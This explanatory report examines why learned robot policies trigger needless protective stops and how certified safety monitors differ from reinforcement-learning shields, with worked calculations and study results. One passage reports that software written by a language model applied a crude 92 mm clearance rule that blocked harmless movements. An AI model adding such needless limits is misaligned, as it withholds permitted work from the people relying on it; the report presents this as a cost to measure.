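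*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, assessed run-time assurance alongside other ways of reducing risk. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and concludes that assurance methods need significant advances before AI systems can perform safety-critical tasks. In FAA-sponsored research on assuring the learned function directly, Paul, Prince and colleagues base the safety argument for machine-learning systems on "overarching properties", which require that developers intended the right behaviour, implemented it correctly and introduced no unacceptable side effects.

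The main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is still unpublished. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to resolve. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

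Unlike F3269, the draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented sets out how to assure the learned function itself. It covers only models trained by supervised learning and then frozen, and only up to assurance level C. A controller whose failure could be catastrophic needs level A, so the draft does not cover it. Many robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations, a form of supervised learning, but others use reinforcement learning, which the committee has left to a second issue of the document.

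F3269 has been available since 2017, but no regulator appears to have accepted it as a means of compliance, a recognised way for a manufacturer to show that an aircraft meets the rules. In the first edition, ASTM expected regulators to accept it for drones. In the second, ASTM hoped more generally that the standard would provide a way to accept functions that have been difficult to certify.

The FAA does accept other ASTM standards. *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the agency recognised F3264-25 as a means of compliance with 65 sections of its rules for small aeroplanes. The provisions Ryan describes cover subjects such as stalls, structural loads, lightning and batteries. Manufacturers may propose a method other than an accepted standard, so a company that wants to rely on F3269 can still make its case to the FAA, but it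 has to do so for its own aircraft.

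## Why do generated motions cause needless stops?

A needless stop is a protective stop made when continuing would have harmed nobody. It wastes production time, and often someone has to find the cause and restart the arm. Factory staff can lose patience with a monitor that keeps interfering, just as military pilots would have switched off Auto-GCAS if it had done so. In a taught program, a technician can correct the movement that caused the stop, and the correction lasts, but a planner or a learned policy may run into the same problem somewhere else an hour later.

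### Three causes of the same stop

To an operator, most protective stops look alike: the arm stands still and the screen shows a warning. The stop can have three quite different causes:

- The motion reaches a configured limit, such as a maximum joint speed or a zone boundary.
- The drives cannot follow the command, because it changes too abruptly, demands too much force or pushes the arm against something solid.
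- A person or an object enters an area that a scanner or light curtain monitors.

The controller usually logs different causes of a stop separately. Universal Robots' *C191 Safety system violation* lists different codes for violations of joint position, joint speed, tool position and tool speed, and some codes identify the joint. If the arm fails to follow its path, the controller logs another code, which Universal Robots' *C153 Position deviates from path* attributes to a collision or an incorrect setting. ABB likewise reports a tool-speed violation separately from excessive lag between the commanded and actual position.

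Excessive lag is the hardest of these to interpret, because an arm can fall behind its target either when something blocks it or when the target moves too fast. The controller has to stop in both cases, and often only an inspection shows whether the stop was needless.

A few stops are unrelated to the motion or the surroundings. Universal Robots' *Protective Stop Service Note* (2020) gives the example of a two-channel safety input whose signals arrive more than 48 ms apart.

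### Jumps between action sequences

A learned policy usually computes its next short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, while the arm carries out the current one. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), that computation takes 50 to 300 ms for large policies that combine vision and language. A tool moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 to 150 mm in that time, so the new chunk is based on an outdated image. Unless the developer adds a correction, the new chunk may not match the one it replaces.

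Two reasonable chunks can also disagree. If a gripper can pass an obstacle on either side, one chunk may go left and the next right. *SEAM* (2026) explains that policies that can represent several good continuations are vulnerable to this because they choose each chunk independently.

*Leap-VLA* (2026) measured the jump between chunks on a system that replaced its chunk every half second. Without correction, the movement at the boundary averaged 1.9 times the mean movement within a chunk. Suppose the policy sends 50 targets a second to a tool moving at 0.5 m/s. The normal step would be 10 mm and the step at the boundary would be 19 mm. The tool would have to speed up from 0.5 to 0.95 m/s within 20 ms, an acceleration of 22.5 m/s².

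Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives a maximum tool acceleration of 9 m/s² for the Franka Research 3, an arm that many laboratories use. At 50 targets a second, an average jump would exceed this limit at any tool speed above 0.2 m/s. The interface aborts the motion when a command exceeds a limit, so software between the policy and the arm has to smooth the jump first.

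Rotations cause similar trouble. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), a learned policy sent a Franka arm about ten commands a second. Large rotation commands could cause controller errors, so the researchers scaled all rotations down to a tenth of their size and capped each at 0.25 radians. At ten commands a second, the cap corresponds to 2.5 radians per second, which is the rotational speed limit Franka Robotics lists for the tool.

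A smooth policy can still produce a jump if some of its commands go missing. Franka Robotics' *Troubleshooting* lists lost network packets as a cause of the same error. Taught programs can also have this problem. Universal Robots warns that a wait command between two fast movements can stop the arm so abruptly that it triggers a protective stop. A technician can find and change that command, but a policy may produce a new jump with every chunk.

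### A slow tool and a fast joint

Near a singularity, such as when the arm is almost straight, even a slow tool movement can push a joint past its speed limit.

Suppose an upper arm and a forearm are each 0.4 m long, and the tool moves directly away from the shoulder at 0.25 m/s, the highest speed permitted for teaching. Let *L* be the length of each link, *v* the tool's speed and θ the elbow's bend, with 0 degrees meaning a straight arm. The distance from the shoulder to the tool is 2*L* cos(θ/2). Differentiating this gives the speed at which the elbow has to turn:

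ω = *v* / (*L* sin(θ/2))

| Elbow bend | Distance from shoulder to tool | Elbow speed |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.57 m | 0.9 rad/s |
| 60° | 0.69 m | 1.25 rad/s |
| 30° | 0.77 m | 2.4 rad/s |
| 20° | 0.79 m | 3.6 rad/s |
| 10° | 0.80 m | 7.2 rad/s |

Franka Robotics gives a maximum elbow speed of 2.62 rad/s for its arm. With that limit, the arm in the example would stop with the tool 0.78 m from the shoulder, about 2 cm short of full reach, even though the tool's speed had not changed.

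Commands that specify joint angles avoid this problem, and Universal Robots recommends them when the tool doesn't need to follow a straight line. Many learned policies output tool movements instead, including those that Kim and colleagues used to insert and solder motor cables. Other software converts these movements into joint angles, and the policy may have no information about which poses are singular.

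The same mismatch appears when a robot copies a person whose arm has different proportions. *Bimanual Telemanipulation with Force and Haptic Feedback through an Anthropomorphic Avatar System* (2023) describes a remotely controlled robot whose arms stopped three times in six competition scenarios. On the first day, a forceful high five and a wave each caused a stop. The paper explains that fairly slow movements of the operator's arm required high joint speeds from the robot. A policy trained on human movements could also require such speeds.

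### Planning with the wrong limits

Planners commonly take their speed limits from the robot's data sheet, while the integrator sets lower limits in the monitor. If the integrator limits the elbow in the example to 1.25 rad/s, the tool can keep its speed only up to 0.69 m from the shoulder. A planner that assumes a limit of 2.62 rad/s would allow the same speed for the next 9 cm, and the monitor would stop the arm there.

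Planners that minimise travel time make needless stops more likely, because the fastest way along a path normally keeps at least one joint or motor at its limit throughout. If the monitor's speed limit is even slightly lower than the planner's, any movement long enough to reach full speed will trigger a stop.

Even the speed on the data sheet may not be available everywhere. Franka Robotics lowers the permitted speed of a joint as it approaches the end of its range, so that it has room to brake. For the base joint, at a distance *s* from the end of its range, the limit in radians per second is

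the smaller of 2.62 and √(12*s*) − 0.66

and never less than zero. The joint may turn at full speed until it is about 0.9 radians, or 51 degrees, from the end. At 0.3 radians the limit is 1.24 rad/s, less than half the maximum. A user's report in a software repository, Fraunhofer's *Joint velocity violation when at joint limits*, describes the result: an operator steering the arm remotely could trigger a speed violation although the software had already scaled the commands to fixed limits.

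Franka Robotics also suggests a simpler set of limits that apply at every position in a reduced range. They cap the arm's second joint at 1 rad/s, well under half its rated speed. The planner then doesn't have to calculate limits that change with position, but the arm loses both speed and reach.

A similar mismatch can occur at zone boundaries if the planner uses the tool's exact shape instead of the monitor's simplified solids. If one of these solids extends 30 mm beyond the real gripper, a path that clears the boundary by 20 mm in the planner's model still triggers a stop.

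### Faulty and unfamiliar images

A policy that normally stays well within its limits can exceed them when its camera images are wrong. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T policy. They either replaced one camera's image with a black frame or kept repeating an old image, while the other camera and the joint readings continued to work. The table shows how often at least one joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit when the fault was present from the start.

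| Camera input | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Scene camera black | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 85% | 60% |
| Wrist camera black | 0% | 3% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 38% | 82% |

When the image was frozen, the policy's commands at first resembled its normal ones. With the wrist camera frozen, the directions of the frozen-image and normal commands were almost identical for the first 20 steps but almost unrelated after 50 steps. One plausible explanation is that the image never shows the arm getting closer to its goal, so the policy keeps commanding movement towards it.

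Many of these stops would not be needless. When the scene camera was frozen, π0.5 pressed on something with more than 100 N for at least five consecutive steps in 37 per cent of runs. A joint-speed limit that stopped the arm before such a contact would have been useful, even though the integrator had set it for another purpose.

The simulation may overstate how often real arms would stop. Suh and colleagues repeated the test on a small real arm, with ten trials for each condition. The frozen cameras again reduced task success but, unlike in simulation, the arm did not consistently come closer to its joint limits. Unfamiliar objects or lighting might also produce extreme commands, but these tests covered only camera faults.

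### Production time lost on a motor line

The clearest figures for lost production time come from stops that people and objects caused, not the robot's motion. Kim and colleagues ran their soldering workstation without a fence on a production line in a South Korean factory of the robot maker Neuromeka. It produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, excluding three interruptions for a jammed solder feeder and missing cables. Workers approached every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and collect finished motors.

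A laser sensor scanned the workstation in three dimensions, and a neural network estimated which parts of the space were occupied. The arms stopped if something entered the area where they worked, and slowed to 70 per cent of their speed if it was only in a surrounding strip. They resumed by themselves afterwards.

To compare this monitor with alternatives, the team recorded sensor data and robot movements while the workstation produced ten motors, then replayed the data to calculate how much time each method would have added. One alternative used zones that grow with the speed of each part of the arm. The other, which represented common industrial practice, stopped the robot whenever the sensor detected anything within 0.2 m of the table. The right-hand column applies the results to the robot's normal cycle of 159 seconds per motor.

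| Method | Added production time | Motors in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| No slowing or stopping | 0% | 181 |
| Neural 3D monitor | 9% | 166 |
| Speed-dependent zones | 11% | 163 |
| Stop at a fixed distance | 23% | 147 |

The full run supports the estimate for the 3D monitor. At 159 seconds each, 108 motors would take 4 hours and 46 minutes, and the actual run took about 8 per cent longer. The difference between 9 and 11 per cent means little in a sample of ten motors.

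The fixed-distance method lost more than twice as much time as the 3D monitor, partly because it only stops the arms, whereas the 3D monitor slows them before stopping them. The monitor's neural network is also better at ignoring clutter, which had caused many false detections with an earlier, simpler method. Certified scanners can also slow a robot before stopping it, so a factory could recover part of the difference without a neural network, but the rest depends on a network that nobody has certified.

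These percentages measure all the time lost to people and objects, not only needless stops. Some of the pauses may have prevented injuries, but Kim and colleagues do not estimate how many.

### Stops caused by the motion itself

Few published studies count how often generated motion stops a robot when nobody is nearby. Papers on learned policies usually report the share of tasks completed, and a run that ends in a protective stop may count as a failure. Kim and colleagues report no stop of this kind, but they list only the interruptions that held up production, and their system used learned policies only for selected steps.

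*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) gives one of the few clear counts of needless stops, though for a scripted movement. A robot pushed a socket onto a bolt that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. With a rigid motion controller, excessive force triggered the safety stop in all 20 trials, and someone had to reset the robot each time. With a controller that let the arm give way under force, none of 20 trials ended in a stop. The stop rate can therefore depend strongly on the controller, but a normal production run would contain far fewer misaligned bolts.

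*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports related counts for software that language models wrote for two real arms. The software written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 turned the gripper to line up each cube with the one below it in a tower. High in the tower, the planner accepted all 17 movements in which the gripper pointed within 10 degrees of the line from the arm's base, but only 4 of 34 when the angle was 30 to 43 degrees. A small change in how the gripper holds an object can therefore determine whether the arm can make the movement.

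OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that kept the gripper about 92 mm from every other cube, however low that cube was. This rule blocked eight attempts. When Wang and colleagues replayed them with a rule that accounted for height, the program found a path in seven. These refusals show how a crude margin can block harmless motion. They were not protective stops, because uncertified software refused the movements before the arm made them.

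Universal Robots considers an application with daily protective stops to be badly designed, which gives a rough standard for an acceptable rate. At 159 seconds per motor, Kim and colleagues' workstation could produce 181 motors in an uninterrupted eight-hour shift. Each motor requires seven learned movements (one grasp, three insertions and three soldering movements), so a shift involves about 1,270. To average less than one stop a shift, the policies would have to cause a stop in fewer than one movement in 1,270. A test of 150 trials, the number Kim and colleagues used for each task, is too small to show this, because even with no stops it would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below one in 50.

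### Worn brakes and frequent demands

In a category 0 stop, the mechanical brakes absorb the energy of the moving arm. That energy rises with the square of the speed, so a stop from 2 m/s puts 16 times as much heat into the brakes as one from 0.5 m/s. Repeated hard stops wear the brakes, and worn brakes may need more distance. If the braking rate falls from 5 to 4 m/s², an arm that reacts in 0.1 s and moves at 2 m/s needs 0.7 m to stop instead of 0.6 m. A zone boundary set for the original stopping distance is then 10 cm too close. A category 1 or 2 stop causes much less brake wear because the motors do most of the slowing.

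Frequent demands do not invalidate the hourly failure rates in ISO 13849-1, but the standard requires a separate calculation for relays and other parts that wear with each operation. Let *B* be the number of operations after which 10 per cent of the parts have failed dangerously, and *n* the number of operations per year. The mean time to a dangerous failure is

*B* / (0.1*n*)

With a *B* of one million, a relay that opens ten times a day has a mean time of about 2,700 years. If it opens once a minute, day and night, the mean time falls to 19 years, and the standard calls for replacing it after a tenth of that time. A few dozen needless stops a day therefore hardly affect the relays.

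As in the aviation model, frequent demands on the monitor matter more once it has failed unnoticed. If a policy reaches a limit ten times a day and a person is within reach 1 per cent of the time, the arm exceeds a limit with someone nearby after ten days on average. For a taught program that reaches a limit once a year, the average is 100 years. But frequent stops also test the monitor. If a robot that normally stops ten times a day runs for a week without stopping, a technician should check whether the monitor still works.

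Each stop can also bring someone to the robot to clear or inspect it. An integrator who chose the performance level assuming one visit a day may have to repeat the risk assessment if there are twenty.

### Resets and widened limits

Universal Robots requires trained staff to investigate every protective stop and prohibits programs that reset them automatically. The company's *Ignoring Robot Stops* warns that resetting a stop without a review hides faults and can increase the risk of injury. If a cell has ten needless stops a day and one real collision a month, about one stop in 300 comes from a real collision. An operator who has reset hundreds of stops without finding anything may not look for a trapped hand the next time.

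Universal Robots' remedies for needless stops are harder to apply to a learned policy. The company tells users to re-teach positions, smooth the transitions between them and reduce acceleration. To find motions that come close to the force limit, a technician can temporarily lower the limit, run the program and note where it stops. A policy has no stored positions to re-teach, and a single run reveals only some of the motions that come close to the limit. The integrator has to retrain the policy or filter its commands, which can take weeks, whereas raising a limit takes minutes.

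Official documentation can make that shortcut look routine. When a safety rule, such as a speed limit, blocks commands from outside software, Franka Robotics' troubleshooting page advises the user to disable or remove the rule. The entry does not mention repeating the risk assessment. This advice concerns an interface that researchers often use, and it does not show how many factories remove safety rules or bypass protective devices.

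Raising a speed limit also makes the distances calculated from it too short. Suppose an integrator placed a zone boundary 0.2 m from a walkway because the arm stops within that distance from 1 m/s. If someone raises the limit to 1.5 m/s to prevent needless stops, the arm needs about 0.38 m to stop and can reach almost 0.18 m into the walkway. The monitor would not prevent this even though it still works as certified, so the integrator has to recalculate the boundary and validate it again before anyone uses the higher limit.

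## How does a certified monitor differ from a reinforcement-learning shield?

Most certified monitors can only stop the arm, so the arm stops often if its policy often reaches the monitor's limits. A reinforcement-learning shield checks each action before the robot carries it out and can substitute a safe one, so work can continue where a monitor would have stopped the arm. Designers can prove mathematically that some shields are safe, but that proof does not make a shield a certified safety function.

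In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. At each step it receives the state of its surroundings and outputs an action, and a reward function scores the result. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. The policy has to try many poor actions to discover which ones raise the reward. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that could damage itself or harm nearby workers while learning to place objects in a factory. Most training therefore takes place in simulation.

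### Specification, model and shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield before training starts. The designer supplies a simplified model of how the surroundings respond to actions, and a safety specification that states in a formal language what must always or never happen. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which, each round, the surroundings make any move the model allows and the shield then selects an action. The algorithm finds the set *W* of states from which the shield can avoid a violation forever, whichever of these moves the surroundings make. The finished shield permits an action only if the next state is certain to be in *W*.

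Alshiekh and colleagues require two properties of a shield:

- **Correctness:** nothing that the policy and the shield do together violates the specification, and the shield always leaves at least one action available.
- **Minimum interference:** the shield blocks an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation that no later action could prevent.

A simple example is a shield for a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, up to 1 litre flows out per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. An integrator uses the same reasoning to place a limit one stopping distance away from a walkway.

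### Three ways to intervene

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by how they handle an unsafe action. For example, a policy might command the arm to move at 1 m/s towards a person 1 m away, where the separation rule with Parma and colleagues' values permits only 0.56 m/s.

- **Masking** removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so it can select only speeds up to 0.56 m/s.
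- **Replacement** lets the policy choose and then substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. The substitute can be a random safe speed, such as 0.3 m/s, or a command from a fail-safe controller that brakes the arm.
- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the one the policy chose, here 0.56 m/s.

Masking is easy when the policy chooses from a short list of actions. For a continuous quantity such as speed, Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the policy's whole output range, but this only works if the full range and the safe range have the same centre. If the arm can normally move at up to 2 m/s towards or away from the person, the method would limit it to 0.56 m/s in both directions, even though moving away quickly harms nobody.

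Aviation engineers know replacement by a fail-safe controller as Simplex. Replacement needs only one safe action, so it takes the least computation. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that replacement also works on a policy that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. A developer could therefore add such a shield to a policy trained by imitating demonstrations.

### Control barrier functions and predictive filters

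For projection, the designer has to describe the safe actions mathematically. One way is a control barrier function, a function *h* of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter permits an action only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, *h* may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the system stays inside.

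Suppose a tool moves straight toward a zone boundary at speed *v*, and *h* is its distance *D* from that boundary. Then d*h*/d*t* is −*v*. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the condition becomes *v* ≤ 2*D*, which permits 1 m/s at 0.5 m from the boundary and 0.5 m/s at 0.25 m. A tool that follows this limit exactly keeps approaching the boundary but never reaches it.

To follow the limit, the tool has to slow down at 2*v*, or 2 m/s² when it moves at 1 m/s. If the designer chose α(*h*) = 10*h* instead, the tool could move at 2 m/s when it is 0.2 m from the boundary, and would then have to brake at 20 m/s². An arm that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 0.4 m to stop from that speed, so it would cross the boundary. The designer can avoid this by including the braking distance in the function, for example with *h* = *D* − *v*²/(2*a*), where *a* is the braking rate. This function reaches zero when the remaining distance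 *D* is just enough to stop.

A predictive safety filter computes a short plan at every step. The plan starts with an action as close as possible to the policy's, respects every limit, and ends in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely, such as standstill. The filter executes only the first action and then plans again. If it finds no plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, which ends safely.

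Suppose the same tool is moving at 1 m/s, 0.25 m from the boundary, its brakes can decelerate it at 5 m/s², and the filter plans every 0.1 s. If the tool keeps its speed for one step, 0.15 m remains and stopping takes 0.1 m, so the filter permits it. A second step at 1 m/s would leave only 0.05 m, which is too little to stop. The closest acceptable action is to slow to 0.78 m/s during that step, which leaves 0.061 m, exactly the braking distance from the new speed. The predictive filter therefore intervenes later than the barrier function with α(*h*) = 2*h*, which would have required the tool to start slowing at 0.5 m.

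According to Krasowski and colleagues, both methods become difficult to apply when obstacles move, because a suitable *h* is hard to find and the safe final state of a plan may not stay safe. One method that calculates the complete safe set in advance is impractical for systems with more than four state variables. A six-joint arm has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint, so shields for robot arms tend to check one movement at a time.

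### A shield for a robot arm

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe such a shield for a six-joint arm that shares a table with a person. It works as follows:

1. Five times a second, the policy outputs a set of joint angles as the next goal, each at most 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees, from the joint's present position.
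2. A planner computes the intended trajectory to that goal, with a gentle acceleration of at most 2 rad/s².
3. The shield runs 250 times a second. It takes the next 4 ms of the intended trajectory and appends a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes the arm to standstill along the same path at up to 10 rad/s².
4. The shield calculates the space that each part of the arm could occupy before standstill, and the space that each part of the person's body could reach in that time at 2 m/s.
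5. If the two do not overlap, the arm executes the 4 ms of intended movement. Otherwise it follows the fail-safe trajectory that the shield verified one step earlier.

The proof that the arm always has a verified stop available is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and makes each further movement only if a verified stop follows it. While the arm brakes, the shield keeps checking new trajectories, so the arm can resume as soon as one passes, without an operator's reset.

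The shield predicts only a short time ahead. Stopping from the maximum joint speed of 2 rad/s takes a little over 0.2 s, during which a hand moving at 2 m/s travels about 0.4 m. If the shield ran only as often as the policy, it would have to allow for another 0.2 s of movement each time and would block many harmless actions.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation. A recorded human figure walked up to the table and worked with a wrench, starting from a slightly different place and moment in each run. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. It had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of runs without the shield and in none with it. Both policies reached the goal in about 65 per cent of runs. The shielded arm ran out of time in another 25 per cent, mostly because the figure blocked the way. In the remaining 10 per cent, the figure walked into the stationary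 arm, which the rule for speed and separation monitoring allows.

In the second experiment, the person stood in the direct path to the goal. The unshielded policy collided in almost every run during the first half of training and in about 25 per cent of later runs, and it never learned to reach the goal. Each collision ended the run, so this policy got little training on the part of the route beyond the person. The shielded policy learned to go around the person.

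The simulation supplied the person's position, and every run used the same recorded movement, so these results don't show how well the shield would work in a factory. The lack of dangerous collisions mainly confirms that the program correctly implements the method covered by the proof.

### Permitting contact of limited energy

A shield that prevents all contact with a moving arm is no use for tasks such as handing over a tool. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), a set of simulated training tasks, therefore added a safe but very slow mode that reduces the arm's speed to 5 mm/s before any possible contact.

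*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* replaces the fixed speed with limits on the arm's kinetic energy. Its SARA shield still uses intended and fail-safe trajectories, but it now also allows a movement if the energy at every possible contact is below a threshold for that body part, tool shape and type of contact. For a sharp edge striking a hand, the threshold is 0.375 J if the hand can recoil and 0.02 J if the arm could clamp it against something. At one contact point, the arm's calculated effective mass is 4.3 kg, so these thresholds correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 m/s.

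SARA shield treats clamping as possible unless the gap between a section of the arm and the table stays wider than the body part, or every point on that section is moving away from the table.

To compare methods, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. They then simulated how far a robot would have moved along its path in the same space, as a share of the distance it would have covered without any protection. The table gives the averages for a blunt tool.

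| Method | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop while anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 7% |
| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 39% |
| Stop just in time before contact, as in the 2022 shield | 59% |
| Limit energy, and assume that every contact clamps | 82% |
| Limit energy by type of contact | 93% |

In a test with a real robot arm working beside people, the arm completed 94 per cent of its path with SARA shield and 56 per cent when it had to stop before contact. The gap is large partly because the tasks kept people within reach almost all the time. In a cell that people enter every quarter of an hour, a simple stop would delay the robot far less.

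The team also drove the arm against a force-measuring device, five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 contacts exceeded its force limit. The team entered the person's position by hand, so these tests checked the energy calculation but not the tracking of people. SARA shield's guarantee also assumes that nobody moves into a painful contact. It covers only the first impact. A separate reaction has to relieve the pressure on a clamped hand, which took up to 100 ms in the tests.

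### One excessive command under a shield and a monitor

A certified monitor and a projecting shield respond differently when a policy commands 1 m/s where only 0.56 m/s is permissible. The shield calculates the permissible speed from the person's position and sends 0.56 m/s to the drives, so the arm never exceeds the limit and the task continues at a lower speed.

A certified monitor checks the robot's actual motion, not the policy's command. Suppose a scanner has detected a person and activated a speed limit of 0.56 m/s while the arm is moving at 0.4 m/s. If the arm accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches the limit after 0.08 s, and the monitor triggers a stop only then. If the policy lowers its command before that, the monitor does not intervene. A controller such as Universal Robots', which slows the arm before it reaches some limits, behaves more like a shield in this respect, but the integrator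 fixes its limits in advance.

| | Certified monitor | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The arm's measured position and speed, and signals from doors or scanners | The proposed action, the arm's state and the position of people |
| Which model it relies on | The dimensions of the arm and tool, the payload and the stopping distance | How the arm and people could move over the next fraction of a second |
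| What it does | Usually stops the arm | Removes, replaces or corrects the action |
| What its designers prove | Usually nothing about the cell as a whole | That no permitted action leads to harm, if the model is right |
| What a testing body certifies | How reliably the hardware and software enforce the limits | Nothing, in the shields described here |

The shield's guarantee depends on an accurate model. If a camera places the person at 2 m when the true distance is 1 m, the same separation rule permits 1.41 m/s, and the shield passes the command for 1 m/s unchanged. The proof remains correct, because it only covers measurements within the stated error. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into their game. The shield wins if the surroundings behave in a way the model excludes, since no shield can guarantee anything when its model doesn't hold.

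A certified monitor also relies on a model, and it can give wrong results if the tool length is wrong. But its model has fewer parts than a shield's, most of them stay constant during a shift, and the integrator can check them with a tape measure.

### Why a proof does not give a performance level

A proof about a shield is conditional: if the assumptions hold, the arm harms nobody in the ways the specification covers. A performance level is a claim about how often equipment fails dangerously, together with rules for developing it. The two are connected by

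λ ≤ λ(sensing) + λ(computing) + λ(braking) + λ(model)

where λ is the rate at which the shield permits or fails to prevent a dangerous movement. The terms on the right are the rates at which a sensor gives a position outside its stated error, a computer miscalculates or responds late, the arm fails to follow its braking trajectory, and a person or a load behaves in a way that the model excludes. The proof eliminates a fifth term, for errors in the decision rule itself, but does not provide a value for any of the others.

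PL d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A shield that runs 250 times a second makes 900,000 checks an hour. If every wrong approval were dangerous, the shield could make at most one wrong approval in about 900 billion checks and still meet PL d. No test could establish that rate directly, so the evidence must come from the failure rates of the components and from the way engineers developed the software.

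SARA shield's developers call it certifiable because it uses formal methods and accounts for delays and measurement errors. Those are useful ingredients, but an integrator who wanted to run a shield as a safety function would need considerably more:

- **Safety-rated sensing of people.** The arm shields above depend on the position of each body part, which the team measured with a motion-capture system. Thumm and Althoff note that a light curtain would also work but would make the robot more cautious, because it gives much less information.
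- **Evidence that the model fits the cell.** Tests have to show that the real arm stops within the predicted space with every payload and tool, and with worn brakes.
- **Rated hardware with guaranteed timing.** Two channels would have to carry out the check, and a missed 4 ms deadline would have to trigger a stop.
- **Software developed to the standard.** Proving a formula correct does not prove that the code matches it. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left their projection method without a solution, and warn that such errors can cause unsafe actions.
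- **A rated way to stop.** The fail-safe trajectory depends on the controller and the drives. A separate circuit would have to supervise the braking and cut the power if the arm left the trajectory.

Some recent shields have no proof either. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a neural network estimates which actions are safe, and the filter searches for the approved action closest to the one the policy chose. If it finds none, a learned fallback takes over. Such a filter can handle systems too complex for exact calculation, but its safety depends on how well the estimator and the fallback have learned.

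Running an uncertified shield inside the limits of a certified monitor is cheaper than certifying the shield. The shield can then reduce stops, while the safety case depends only on the monitor.

### Training with a shield

A shield changes what a policy experiences during training, and therefore what it learns. Its most direct benefit is letting the policy explore without causing damage. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, which ranged from the water tank to a simulated car, the shielded policies never violated their specifications and in most cases learned faster. Krasowski and colleagues used five algorithms to train policies to balance a pendulum and steady a simulated drone. The unshielded policies still broke the safety limits occasionally after they had stopped improving.

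*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a suitable filter can still produce the best policy that the safety constraint allows, which addresses engineers' concern that constant correction would hold a policy back. In practice, a policy often needs less correction as training proceeds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter altered a drifting car's steering heavily at first and only slightly by the end of training.

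Whether a policy learns to avoid corrections depends on whether doing so increases its reward. Under a projecting shield, a policy that commands 1 m/s moves at 0.56 m/s and earns the same reward as one that commands 0.56 m/s, so the reward does not discourage the excessive command. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield always replaces the unsafe action with a safe one, but the shield then has to stay on after training. They warn that the finished policy may still choose some unsafe actions even if the designer adds a penalty for them.

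Hamilton and colleagues measured this reliance by training 880 policies and testing them with the safety filter on and off. The table shows the share of successful runs for one learning algorithm and a filter that switched to a backup controller. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that fell as it approached another craft, much like the limit on a robot arm approaching a person.

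| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Reliance on the filter was strongest in two-dimensional docking, where the success rate of policies trained without a penalty fell by almost two thirds once the filter was off. A penalty reduced the drop but did not remove it. Results also varied between policies that differed only in the random numbers used for training, so a developer cannot assume that a second training run will turn out like the first. Across all the experiments, policies trained without a filter and penalized for each violation were consistently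 among the best when run without a filter. Training this way is an option only where violations do no harm, as in simulation.

*CBF-RL* (2025) found the same pattern with control barrier functions. A policy trained with the filter but no reward for safe behaviour did much worse when the filter was removed, while a policy trained with both still reached its goal. Krasowski and colleagues found that penalizing each intervention improved performance and reduced the number of interventions.

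Some training methods also deliberately let a policy rely on its shield. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained policies to choose how long to wait between commands. With a shield, they learned to wait longer, and policies without one needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many commands. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the policy's reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* also uses the same filter in training and in operation, so the policy learns to choose strategies that the filter seldom has to override.

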